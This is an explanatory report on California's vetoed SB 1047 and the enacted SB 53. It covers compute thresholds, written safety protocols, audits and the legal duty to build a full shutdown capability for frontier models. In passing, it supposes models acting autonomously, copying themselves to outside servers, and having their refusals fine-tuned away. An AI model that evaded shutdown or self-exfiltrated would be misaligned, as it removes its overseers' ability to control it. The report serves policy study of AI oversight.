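# California's SB 1047 and SB 53: the shutdown and reasonable-care duties that were vetoed, and the transparency law that replaced them

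## The two bills and the background needed to read them

In August 2024 the California Legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have placed binding safety duties on the companies that build the largest artificial intelligence models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. On 29 September 2025 he signed Senate Bill 53, by the same author. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow their own plans for handling catastrophic risk, but it sets no safety standard that the plans must meet.

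Both bills cover only a small part of AI regulation. They concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and harms on the scale of mass casualties or hundreds of millions of dollars in damage. They do not cover biased hiring software, copyright or deepfakes. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, and the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presented SB 53 as a way to fill that gap.

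### How developers make and release a large model

A large AI model is stored as a file of numbers called "model weights". The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the vetoed bill, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. To train a language model, a developer feeds it a huge body of text, has it repeatedly predict the next fragment, and uses each error to adjust the weights. This takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months.

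Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests or specialise in some task. It takes far fewer resources than the original training. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for a June 2024 hearing, compared the amounts of text involved. Leaked and possibly unreliable specifications suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text). OpenAI claimed that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. On those figures, the original training used about 65 million times as much text as it takes to start changing the model's behaviour. This makes a safety law harder to design, because someone who wants to remove a model's refusals needs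 far fewer resources than the company that built it.

Whether an outsider can do that depends largely on how the developer releases the model. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through a website or a programming interface, so they can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. Others publish the weights, which lets anyone with suitable hardware download, run and alter the model. The developer of such an open-weight model cannot recall the copies. The committee's staff, who used the looser term "open source", wrote that publishing a model lets outside experts examine it but also lets ill-intentioned users modify it.

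### Why legislators count operations

A law whose duties begin before training needs a test that works before the model exists. Nobody can examine an untrained model's abilities, but its developer knows roughly how much computing the training run will use. This is measured in FLOPs, each a single arithmetic operation on a computer. The key figure in both California bills is 10^26 FLOPs, or a hundred trillion trillion operations.

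Computing serves here as a proxy for capability. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases on AI development, calls it a useful proxy in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) because models trained with more computing tend to score better on standard tests. Other governments had also used computing thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, and President Biden's 2023 executive order set reporting requirements above 10^26 until his successor revoked it.

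SB 1047 defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, based on average cloud-computing prices when training began. A fine-tuned version of a covered model counted as a separate covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The cost threshold would have excluded start-ups and university groups, and later models of the same size could have fallen below it as computing got cheaper. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds by regulation, but the $100 million threshold could have changed only through annual inflation adjustments, starting in 2026, or a new statute. SB 53 keeps 10^26 operations as the threshold for a frontier model but replaces the cost test with a company revenue test, which determines which developers have heavier duties.

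In June 2024, no known model had reached the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection put the most advanced systems at roughly a tenth of that and described the bill's targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The gap was probably smaller. Epoch AI later estimated that two models already on the market, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, took 2.1 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 operations to train. The larger figure is about half the threshold. Epoch rates both estimates as low in precision.

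The first model that Epoch AI places above the threshold, xAI's Grok-3, came out in February 2025, less than five months after the veto, and was trained with an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's 2026 summary of findings lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26, or five times the threshold. Larger runs may exist. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, a chapter of its yearly AI Index, the leading laboratories have stopped reporting the size of their models, so outsiders must estimate. One informal calculation, posted on the forum LessWrong in connection with *My picture of the present in AI*, puts two newer models, Mythos and Spud, at around 10^27. It relies on a guess at the size of the chip cluster and assumes three months of training at 40 percent utilisation, so it is only as reliable as those assumptions.

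Epoch projected in 2025 that about 30 notable models would be trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. Its researchers concluded that any law with a fixed threshold must either cope with many models or raise the threshold over time.

Counting training operations has a second weakness, which has grown since 2024. A developer can also use computing when the model answers, by letting it reason at length or by sampling many attempts and keeping the best. Neither the European threshold nor the revoked American one counts this computing, which leaves a loophole. *Beyond Training* (2026) illustrates it with hypothetical figures, in which a capability takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass and perhaps only 10^24 in a model that works longer on each answer. Newsom raised a different objection in his veto message, that a model's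 size and cost are poor guides to how risky its use will be.

### How a California bill becomes law

A California bill must pass both houses of the Legislature, the 40-seat Senate and the 80-seat Assembly. Committees hear it first. Their staff publish an analysis, and members often make their approval depend on amendments. The full house then votes, and the other house repeats the process. If the second house changes the text, the first must agree to the changes. Clerks then prepare the final, "enrolled" version and send it to the governor, who can sign it, veto it, or let it become law without a signature. Bills rarely become law unsigned, according to the television station KTVU's *Gov. Newsom vetoed these California bills*.

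SB 1047 was amended repeatedly before it passed. Plural Policy, which runs a public database of state legislation, lists the text introduced on 7 February 2024 and eight amended versions by 3 July. Three Senate committees approved the bill with no votes against, and the full Senate passed it 32 to 1. It was amended again on 15 August. According to Tech Policy Press's legislative tracker, the Assembly then passed the bill 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30 to 9 the next day.

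Commentary from 2024 discusses different versions of SB 1047, so readers need to check which one a writer was using. The June text, for example, would have created a state office called the Frontier Model Division and required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models would not pose an unreasonable risk. The enrolled bill contained neither provision.

A veto is close to final. Overriding one takes two-thirds of each house, which means 27 votes in the Senate (California State Senate, *Governor’s Vetoes*, 2024) and 54 in the Assembly. SB 1047 had passed the Senate with three votes more than an override needs, but passed the Assembly with six too few. The Legislature also has only 60 days to take up a veto, not counting joint recesses (California State Assembly, 2024). Overrides seldom happen, according to the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters (2024), which reported that Newsom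 vetoed nearly 16 percent of the roughly 1,200 bills that reached him that year.

### The people and groups involved

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills. In California, a bill's author is always a legislator, while its sponsors are the outside organisations that propose it or campaign for it. The sponsors of SB 1047 were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth-led advocacy group. The Action Fund is the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which in May 2023 had published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it, and supporters of the bill could cite those signatures to the industry a year later.

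The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), the analysis for the bill's first hearing in April, listed technology companies and labour organisations among the bill's supporters. The organised opposition came from trade associations, which by June included the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress.

California's Attorney General enforces SB 53 and would have enforced SB 1047. SB 1047 would have let the office sue for damages, court orders and penalties tied to the cost of training the model. SB 53 lets it seek a civil penalty for noncompliance (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53, and between the two bills he convened a group of academics whose report shaped the second.

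### What SB 1047 would have required

The enrolled bill based its main requirements on "critical harm", which covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or a model acting with little human supervision in ways that would be serious crimes if a person did them. Other harms of comparable gravity also counted.

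SB 1047 would have imposed three duties on developers to address that harm. First, before training began, a developer had to be able to promptly shut down the training, the model and every derivative of the model under the developer's control. Second, the developer had to take reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law, to keep its models from posing an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm. Third, also before training, it had to have a written safety and security protocol that described protections, testing procedures and the conditions for a shutdown in enough detail for an outsider to check compliance.

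SB 1047 would also have required yearly independent audits and made operators of large computing clusters check the identity of customers buying enough capacity to train a covered model. It would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, protected employees who report dangers, and required a plan for a public computing cluster named CalCompute.

### Conduct rules and disclosure rules

Laws meant to make companies safer use two broad kinds of rule. A conduct rule requires or forbids certain actions; a ban on selling contaminated meat is one example. A disclosure rule requires a company to reveal certain information, such as the ingredients of a packaged food. A butcher who sells contaminated meat breaks the ban even if the label discloses the contamination.

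SB 1047 contained both transparency requirements and rules about how developers built and released models. It would have required developers to publish their protocols, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. It would also have required them to build the shutdown capability and take reasonable care, and barred them from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

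Suppose a developer's tests suggest that its new model would substantially help someone make a biological weapon, but its published plan allows release anyway, with some monitoring of users. Under SB 1047, the release itself could have been unlawful even if the plan was candid, but under a pure disclosure rule the developer complies as long as it has published the plan and described it accurately.

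Under a conduct rule, someone, ultimately a court, must decide what counts as reasonable in a field with few settled tests, and a developer may not learn the answer until after something has gone wrong. Compliance with a disclosure rule is easier to judge, but disclosure makes nobody safer unless customers, investors, journalists or legislators act on what they read.

Supporters of SB 1047 thought its conduct rules were modest. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued that the bill's risk assessments broadly matched procedures the developers already claimed to follow. If so, the bill's main effect on careful companies would have been to let others hold them to those procedures. That matters because a company can rewrite a voluntary policy whenever it likes, whereas a court applying a legal standard can find the policy inadequate.

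A rule requiring a company to follow its own published plan falls between the two. It governs conduct, since the state can penalise a company for departing from the plan, but the company decides what the plan contains. SB 1047 included such a rule and tied it to an outside standard, under which the protocol had to specify protections that would satisfy the duty of reasonable care if the developer carried them out. SB 53 keeps the rule but drops the outside standard, so the Attorney General can pursue a developer for ignoring its plan but not for writing a weak one.

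## Safety duties before training: from a safety certificate to a written protocol, February to August 2024

When Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, the bill required each developer to determine, before training a covered model, whether it could rule out that the finished model would be dangerous. A developer that could do so was exempt from nearly all the bill's other duties. By the end of August, the Legislature had dropped this assessment and required every developer of a covered model to have a written safety and security protocol.

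### The positive safety determination

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Wiener introduced it on 7 February, would have let a developer make a "positive safety determination" about a planned model if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a "hazardous capability" or come close to having one. The developer would have had to leave a reasonable margin for safety and allow for changes that people might make to the model after training.

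A model had a hazardous capability if people could use it to cause a critical harm that would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model. A model that only repeated information available in any library would not have met this test. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out, so a developer could not show that a model lacked hazardous capabilities just by pointing to the refusals it had trained into the model.

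Developers cannot test a model before training it, so the draft let them compare the planned model with another one. A developer could make the determination if the planned model would score lower on every relevant benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) than a model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities or one that already had a positive determination. For example, a company training a large but mediocre model could point to a stronger one that had turned out harmless.

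The comparison required a forecast of the new model's scores. In an explanation that the Senate Judiciary Committee printed in its April analysis, Wiener wrote that average performance rises predictably with the computing used in training, but performance on any single task is harder to predict. This suggests that a forecast would be less reliable for a model's ability to help someone make a weapon, which depends on a few particular tasks.

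A developer that answered yes sent a certificate, under penalty of perjury, to the Frontier Model Division, a proposed office in the state's Department of Technology. It could then train and release the model without a shutdown capability or a protocol, but it still had to report safety incidents. The draft treated a risk as foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model or the federal AI Safety Institute had identified it by the time of release. A developer that had overlooked such a risk was still bound by all the duties it had skipped.

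A developer that did not make a positive determination before training could still train the model, but it first had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the shutdown capability, implement all applicable government and industry guidance, and write a protocol. It also had to "refrain from initiating training" if an unreasonable risk remained that someone, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. After training, the developer had to test the model, and if the results were good, it could make the positive determination then. Otherwise, it could still release the model with safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk remained.

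### The catch-22 objection

The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, argued that developers could not obey this requirement, because they had to train a model to test it but could not train it until they had found it safe. The coalition wrote that the bill would put developers in "a perpetual catch-22" and stop them from training frontier models at all.

The Senate Judiciary Committee answered that the coalition had misread the bill, which required developers to determine *whether* they could make the finding. The committee's staff expected that most could not, and those developers would have to take precautions rather than stop. The committee approved the bill 9 to 0 on 2 April, according to LegiScan's legislative record, *CA SB1047* (2024). The next day, the Chamber still wrote on its advocacy site that developers would have to make a positive safety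 determination before training (CalChamber, 2024).

The committee was right about the determination, but its reply left out the clause on refraining from training, which its own summary of the bill listed. That clause did make the start of training depend on a judgement about a model that had not been built. It was less severe than it sounds, because it applied only if the risk remained after the developer had taken its precautions, and outsiders have little opportunity to misuse a model on well-guarded servers with a working shutdown. Still, the Chamber would have had a better case against this clause than against the one it chose.

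The drafters first tried changing the wording. By 20 March they had added that a developer that wrongly made the determination in good faith still complied with the law if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the other duties. The marked-up text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) shows that in April they renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and replaced "require" with "authorize", so that a developer could skip the procedure and accept the duties. On 5 June the California Legislature published a version that lowered the standard of proof. A developer now had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model lacked a hazardous capability, which under a new definition did not mean full or practical certainty.

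The Chamber repeated its objection in June in nearly the same words, although the exemption had become voluntary. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the objection and removed the exemption. Its staff agreed that it was confusing to ask for a safety assessment of a model before the model existed. They also argued, as the Chamber had not, that it made little sense to exempt some large models entirely when the bill assumed that all models above a certain size were inherently risky. The committee then passed the bill by 8 votes to 0.

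The Chamber had thus helped remove the only way its members could have trained a covered model and avoided the rest of the bill. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy, regretted the loss in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. He thought the exemption had dealt very well with harmless models caught by the size threshold, and that critics had deliberately misrepresented it. He was right that it was useful, because a developer well behind the leaders could have qualified for it by showing that stronger models were harmless.

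Even so, the loss was probably modest. The developer of a weak model could still write a short protocol that relied mainly on the model's weakness. The version of 5 June had also added the $100 million cost test, and the expense of a protocol is unlikely to have decided whether anyone trained a model that cost that much. The committee gave the Frontier Model Division power to change the threshold from 2027, in case models trained with 10^26 operations turned out to be harmless. Raising the threshold would have exempted a whole class of models at once, though later than a single model could have been exempted under the earlier approach.

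The June amendments also replaced the clause on refraining from training with a duty to take other reasonable measures against unreasonable risk. This change appears only in the marked-up text, not in the staff commentary. After it, nothing in the bill forbade a developer to start training on the basis of what the model might turn out to be able to do, and the remaining duties before training were all preparations.

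The committee also dropped the term "hazardous capability" and rewrote the bill around critical harm. Its staff worried about the requirement that the harm be significantly harder to cause without a covered model. They gave the example of a robot that went on a stabbing spree, which the bill might not have covered because the robot's maker could have stabbed people without it. A narrower exclusion replaced the requirement, covering only harms from information that people could already find elsewhere.

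### What the protocol had to contain

The enrolled text that the California Legislature sent to the governor defines a safety and security protocol as documented technical and organisational procedures for managing a model's risks throughout its life. The developer would have had to make compliance with the protocol a condition of training, operating or possessing the model, or of giving outsiders access to it. Section 22603(a)(3) lists nine required items for the protocol, (A) to (I).

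Item (A) required the developer to specify protections that would satisfy its duty of reasonable care, an outside standard that SB 53 later dropped.

Item (B) required the developer to state its commitments objectively and in enough detail for the company or a third party to "readily ascertain" whether it had kept them. A promise to "test regularly for biological risks" would not have met this requirement, but a promise that a named team would run a stated set of tests before each release and report to a named executive probably would have.

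Item (C) required a testing procedure that took reasonable care to evaluate whether the model, or derivatives of it, posed an unreasonable risk. The developer could take its safeguards into account, so it could test the model as customers would use it. Drafts up to June had required the developer to name, before training, specific tests and the results that would be sufficient to show that the model was safe. The final text let it commit to a method and judge the results afterward. That suited a field with no agreed standard for passing, but it also gave critics less basis for challenging a company that released a model after troubling results.

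Items (D) and (E) dealt with what happens after training. Under (D), the developer had to describe how its tests assessed the risks of post-training modifications, which the bill defined broadly enough to include fine-tuning the model, connecting it to tools or data, removing its safeguards and building it into other software. This was demanding for developers of open-weight models, who had to consider what strangers would do with the weights. Under (E), the developer had to explain how its tests addressed the possibility that someone could use the model to modify models or create another covered model in a way that might lead to critical harm. The February draft had no equivalent of (E), which was added by 5 June and is the only item concerned with AI systems that help build other AI systems.

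The remaining items were mostly administrative. Items (F) and (G), which overlapped, required the developer to describe in detail how it would meet its obligations and implement its safeguards. Item (H) required it to describe the conditions under which it would carry out a full shutdown. The developer chose those conditions itself, subject to the same duty of reasonable care. Item (I) required it to describe how it could change the protocol.

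### Keeping the protocol honest

A company can write a good plan and not follow it, so the enrolled bill added further duties. The developer had to implement the protocol as written and make senior staff responsible for ensuring that employees and contractors complied. It had to review the protocol every year in light of the model's capabilities and industry practice. It also had to keep a complete copy, with the date of every revision, for as long as the model remained available and for five years afterward.

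The bill also required the developer to publish the protocol "conspicuously" and send the same version to the Attorney General. The developer could redact only what it reasonably needed to withhold. The Attorney General could ask for the full text, which the bill exempted from the state's public records law. After a material change, the developer had 30 days to publish the new version.

Publication of safety protocols, which later became central to SB 53, was a late addition to SB 1047. From the February version through the June version, developers only had to give their protocols to the proposed Frontier Model Division. The version the Legislature passed dropped the division, and most of what it would have received was to go instead to the Attorney General and the public.

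The drafters, however, relaxed the duty to follow outside guidance. The February text required developers that could not make the positive determination to implement all "covered guidance", which included federal advice, industry best practice and standards "generally recognized" by experts. Trade associations complained that nobody could tell what the term covered. The enrolled bill required developers only to consider industry practice and guidance from reputable bodies. The state's own guidance was not due until 1 January 2027.

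No official had to approve a protocol before training began. A developer could publish a weak protocol and start training the next day, and the state's remedy was to go to court.

### The check before use or release

Section 22603(b) imposed further duties once a model was finished. The developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and record its tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. It also had to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place and to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace the model's actions and any resulting harm back to the model.

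Section 22603(c) then prohibited the developer from using or releasing the model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Under earlier drafts, developers had to "refrain" from releasing such a model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found a Merriam-Webster definition of the verb about keeping oneself from following a passing impulse, and concluded that the draft arguably required a developer only to try its best. It replaced the wording with a plain prohibition.

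The final bill also required this check earlier than the first drafts had. The February text mentioned "commercial, public, or widespread use". The enrolled text required the check before any use other than training, reasonable evaluation or compliance with the law. A company would have had to complete the assessment before its own engineers could write software with an unreleased model, even if it never sold access.

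### Audits and signed statements

From 1 January 2026, a developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would have had access to unredacted material and reported on the company's compliance, any breaches, and its internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge had real authority. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy of the report, send that copy to the Attorney General, and supply the full report on request.

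The enrolled bill's audit requirement was a compromise between earlier versions. The February version called for outside audits "as appropriate". The June amendments would have required developers, from 2028, to obtain a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. The enrolled bill moved audits two years earlier but dropped the certificate, so a critical audit would have embarrassed a company and given the Attorney General evidence, but would not have blocked a release by itself.

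Audits under SB 1047 were to begin in January 2026, but the state did not have to issue binding rules for them until January 2027. For the first year, auditors would have had to follow "best practices for auditors" when few such practices existed. In the 2025–2026 session, the California Legislature was still considering AB 1405, a bill to enrol AI auditors and set minimum standards of competence, transparency and ethics for them. SB 1047's first audits would have come before any such standards, and their quality would have depended heavily on which firm a developer picked.

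The developer also had to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior, within 30 days of first using or releasing a covered model beyond testing and every year while the model remained in commercial or public use. The officer had to assess the critical harms that the model could reasonably cause, report the outcome of the pre-release assessment, and explain how they had verified compliance. Earlier drafts required this filing to be made under penalty of perjury, but the enrolled text dropped that requirement.

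The June version of the bill would have let the Attorney General seek a civil penalty for any violation, but a court order only after harm or under an imminent threat to public safety. The enrolled bill instead would have allowed a court order over any violation, but penalties tied to the cost of training only for violations that caused harm or posed an imminent risk. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote to a member of the Assembly on 23 July asking for a bill that held companies responsible for catastrophes instead of enforcing rules before any harm. Wiener said his August amendments took the company's concerns into account. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors, presented them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* as a response to industry, academic and open-source critics. The amendments met Anthropic's request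 only in part, because the duties before training remained and a court could still enforce them.

### One model, from planning to release

Suppose SB 1047 had become law and a company decided in January 2026 to train a model using 2 × 10^26 operations, which would cost $180 million at cloud prices. Both figures exceed the thresholds, so this is a covered model. The company writes its protocol and puts its head of safety in charge of it. It blacks out the questions it uses to test for knowledge of pathogens, posts the rest on its website and sends the same version to the Attorney General. It keeps the complete protocol in its files. It also secures its servers and builds the shutdown capability, and in March it starts training.

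Training ends in June. Staff can test the model freely because evaluation does not trigger the check. In July the company's engineers ask to use it for daily programming, which does trigger it. The testers follow the published procedure, trying the model as it is, then with its refusals fine-tuned away, then with access to laboratory software. The version without refusals gives useful help with growing a dangerous pathogen, including details that an ordinary person could not find elsewhere.

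The testers must record all this in enough detail for third parties to repeat the work. The bill does not give the public a right to see the test record or require the company to send it to the state. The auditor will see it, and the Attorney General will learn the outcome from the statement of compliance.

The company decides to keep the model on its own servers, block requests about dangerous biology, bar customers from fine-tuning it and watch for misuse. It tests again with these measures in place and concludes that the remaining risk is reasonable. If it had planned to publish the weights, anyone who downloaded them could have removed all of these safeguards, and the same test results might have made the release unlawful.

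Engineers start using the model on 1 August. By 31 August the chief technology officer has signed the statement of compliance and sent it to the Attorney General. The bill exempts protocols and audit reports from the public records law, but not this statement, so a journalist could at least ask for it. The company opens the model to customers in October. In November it discovers that an intruder has copied the weights, and has 72 hours to report the incident to the Attorney General. It tightens its security rules and publishes the revised protocol within 30 days.

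Before the year ends, an outside auditor reads the full protocol and the test record, interviews the head of safety and delivers a report, which the company publishes with redactions. In 2027 the company again reviews the protocol, hires an auditor and signs a statement. Under the February draft, a single certificate in January could have replaced nearly all of these documents if the model had looked weaker on every benchmark than one already cleared.

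### Did anyone know how to test for safety?

After the Legislature passed the bill, CalChamber asked the governor to veto it and told its members that developers would have to "guarantee that no critical harm will ever arise". The enrolled text requires no such guarantee. It refers throughout to reasonable care and unreasonable risk. It also requires the officer who signs the compliance statement to assess the risk that the protocol "may be insufficient" to prevent critical harm, so it does not treat compliance as a guarantee against that harm.

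The trade associations made a better argument in April, when they pointed out that the industry had no settled best practices for these models and urged the Legislature to let the federal AI Safety Institute finish its work first. A developer can write down a testing procedure, but it cannot use that procedure to decide whether to release a model if nobody knows which results indicate danger.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported SB 1047, saw the same difficulty. It told the Senate committee that the $500 million damage threshold would be "extremely challenging to practically assess in preliminary testing". Wiener accepted that it was not yet possible to specify all the appropriate guidelines in full, so he had left the definition of covered guidance open. The committee's staff conceded that the language on developers' obligations was arguably too vague.

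Supporters replied that the companies had already promised to do this work. In July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, they agreed to protect unreleased model weights and to test their systems before release, including for biological and cyber risks, with independent experts doing some of the testing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a United States Senate subcommittee that it was "vital" for companies building the most powerful models to meet safety requirements, including testing the models before release and publishing the results. He said that OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating and improving GPT-4 before releasing it.

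On 21 May 2024, the day the California Senate passed SB 1047, sixteen developers went further by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework defining the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below that level.

These promises refute the claim that developers could not write protocols, test for dangerous abilities or decide in advance when to hold a model back. They are a weaker answer to the complaint about standards, because a company keeps a promise to test by running the tests, whatever the results, and under the Seoul commitments each company set its own limits. SB 1047 would have let a court decide that a company's limit was too high.

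The difficulty was greatest for the release prohibition. Most of the other duties required reasonable care, so a developer that tested competently and got a wrong answer could defend itself by describing its work. The prohibition instead depended on whether an unreasonable risk existed. A court might well have judged that by what the developer could have known at the time, but the bill did not specify this. Specifying it would have met much of the objection while keeping the prohibition.

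Even in 2026, developers have no test that can show a frontier model is safe, which the February draft had asked them to certify before they began training. Testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability by getting the model to display it, but they have no accepted way to show that the ability is absent. A failure to find it may mean only that they did not try hard enough. For example, a tester who allows only quick answers could pass a model that becomes dangerous when a user gives it more computing to answer with, the loophole described in *Beyond Training*.

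That uncertainty supports both sides. A 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a warning that early precautions based on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared. The committee approved SB 53 in July 2025. Its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said in Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) that under the bill developers "will be defining their own safety protocols".

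## The full shutdown capability: what it covered and what it left out

Besides a written protocol, SB 1047 required a developer to have a way to shut down its model in place before training began. Commentators called this a "kill switch", a phrase that does not appear in the enrolled bill. The phrase suggested a device inside the model that someone could trigger on any computer in the world, and the early drafts came close to requiring one. The Legislature passed a much narrower requirement, so a sound objection to the April draft might not apply to the bill passed in August.

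### How the definition changed

The California Legislature's draft of 8 April 2024 defined a full shutdown as the end of a covered model's operation, "including all copies and derivative models", on every computer and storage device in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". This included rented machines. The bill defined a person as any individual, company or other nongovernmental group, so on a literal reading a developer needed the power to stop a copy on a stranger's laptop. The drafters may have meant only devices held by the person carrying out the shutdown, but the draft did not include that limit. For a model on a company's own servers, the two readings required nearly the same thing. The developer of an open-weight model could not have met the literal requirement, because no developer can shut down copies that other people have downloaded.

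The spring definition also did not mention stopping training, even though the developer had to build the shutdown capability before training. The law firm Benesch, in a client alert on an early version, listed the requirement as a full shutdown "of the covered model". A covered model was one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a model halfway through its training run was arguably not yet covered.

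The version that the California Legislature published on 5 June replaced "a person" with the developer of the original model and anyone operating a computing cluster. It also excluded copies obtained under a licence offered to everyone on the same terms, without separate negotiation. Open-weight licences usually work that way. If a university downloaded a model under a standard public licence and ran it on a large commercial cloud, the main definition would cover the copy because the cloud company operated a cluster. The copy would be excluded only because of its licence.

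The licence was a poor basis for the exclusion. Customers of a hosted chatbot also accept standard terms without negotiation, so the exclusion arguably exempted the developer's own public service, the easiest copy to stop. A stolen copy running on a large cluster without a licence still fell within the definition, though the developer had little hope of stopping it. In a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce rightly called the exclusions "unnecessarily difficult to interpret as drafted", and also called them insufficient.

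For the hearing on 18 June, the committee's staff replaced the language about storage devices and licences with a list of what had to stop: the training of a covered model, a covered model, and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". They explained that a developer could now build the capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model instead of into the model. Anyone who has a model's weights can run them with software they choose, so they can usually remove a shutdown switch distributed with the weights. A developer that controls the servers running a model can shut them down to stop it.

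The rewrite also had drafting errors. It defined full shutdown as stopping "any" of the listed items, so a developer could have met the definition by halting a training run while customers kept using the finished model. And the wording about control applied only to derivatives. The European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body that follows media law, included the "either" and "or" when it described this summer version.

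The enrolled text corrected both slips. Under section 22602(k), a full shutdown had to stop every item on the list, and the limit to what a developer controls applied to the original model as well as to its derivatives.

Read literally, the enrolled bill counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, far more than most customers would spend. A version that a hospital chain had fine-tuned for $5,000 would have fallen outside the definition, and the developer could have claimed that it had no duty to be able to shut that version down. The drafters almost certainly did not intend this. A court would probably have found a way to include such copies, because they are still models trained above the threshold and because the bill required courts to construe it liberally.

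### What the final duty required

The enrolled bill that the California Legislature sent to the governor required a developer to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before beginning to train a covered model. Nearby clauses required "reasonable" cybersecurity protections and "reasonable care" over other measures, but the shutdown clause had no such qualifier. A developer whose shutdown did not work could not have defended itself by showing that it had made its best efforts. It would have had to argue about the meaning of "promptly" and "controlled", which the bill did not define.

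The shutdown duty began before training, when the developer had only a training run to stop. By release, there might be thousands of running copies. The bill did not explicitly require the shutdown capability to grow with them, but it did require the developer to re-evaluate its capabilities every year, and the yearly audit covered the shutdown duty. A developer that could stop only its training cluster would not have passed an honest audit once the model was on public sale.

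The duty also applied to models that a company kept to itself. In July 2024 the law firm Foley (2024) noted that the bill's limits on release did not mention private use, so it was unclear what they meant for companies using models in-house. The shutdown duty never had that ambiguity, because a developer plainly controls a model that only its staff use.

The developer decided when to use the capability and wrote the conditions into its protocol. A small change in the bill's wording gave developers more discretion. Up to 5 June, the protocol had to describe the conditions "that would require the execution of a full shutdown", which implied that some events call for a shutdown whatever the developer thinks. From the committee's rewrite onward, it had to describe the conditions under which the developer "would enact" one, so it recorded the developer's intentions.

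A developer would still have been bound by the shutdown conditions in its own protocol. If it had promised to shut down when a model copied itself to an outside server, and the model did so, failing to shut down would have broken the law. The bill also banned using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, so a developer that discovered such a risk after release would have had to stop running the service. That ban did not cover training or reasonable evaluation, so the protocol was the main constraint on training runs.

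A safety incident did not by itself require a shutdown. The bill counted events such as the theft or escape of model weights, the critical failure of technical controls, or a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested as incidents only if they demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The developer had to report an incident but could leave the model running if its protocol allowed that and the remaining risk was reasonable.

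Two provisions limited the duty. Under language added after June, a developer carrying out a full shutdown had to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The developer's duties also did not apply to a product or service to the extent that those duties strictly conflicted with the terms of a federal contract. If a defence agency had bought access to a model on terms that forbade interruption, the developer could have left that service out of its shutdown plan, but would still have had to cover every other use of the model.

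Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have sued developers, and the Board of Frontier Models would have approved thresholds, audit rules and guidance, but neither could have ordered a company to turn off a model. If a developer had no working shutdown capability and nothing had yet gone wrong, the Attorney General could have asked a court to make it build one, but could not have sought a penalty unless the public was in imminent danger.

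### The duty on computing clusters

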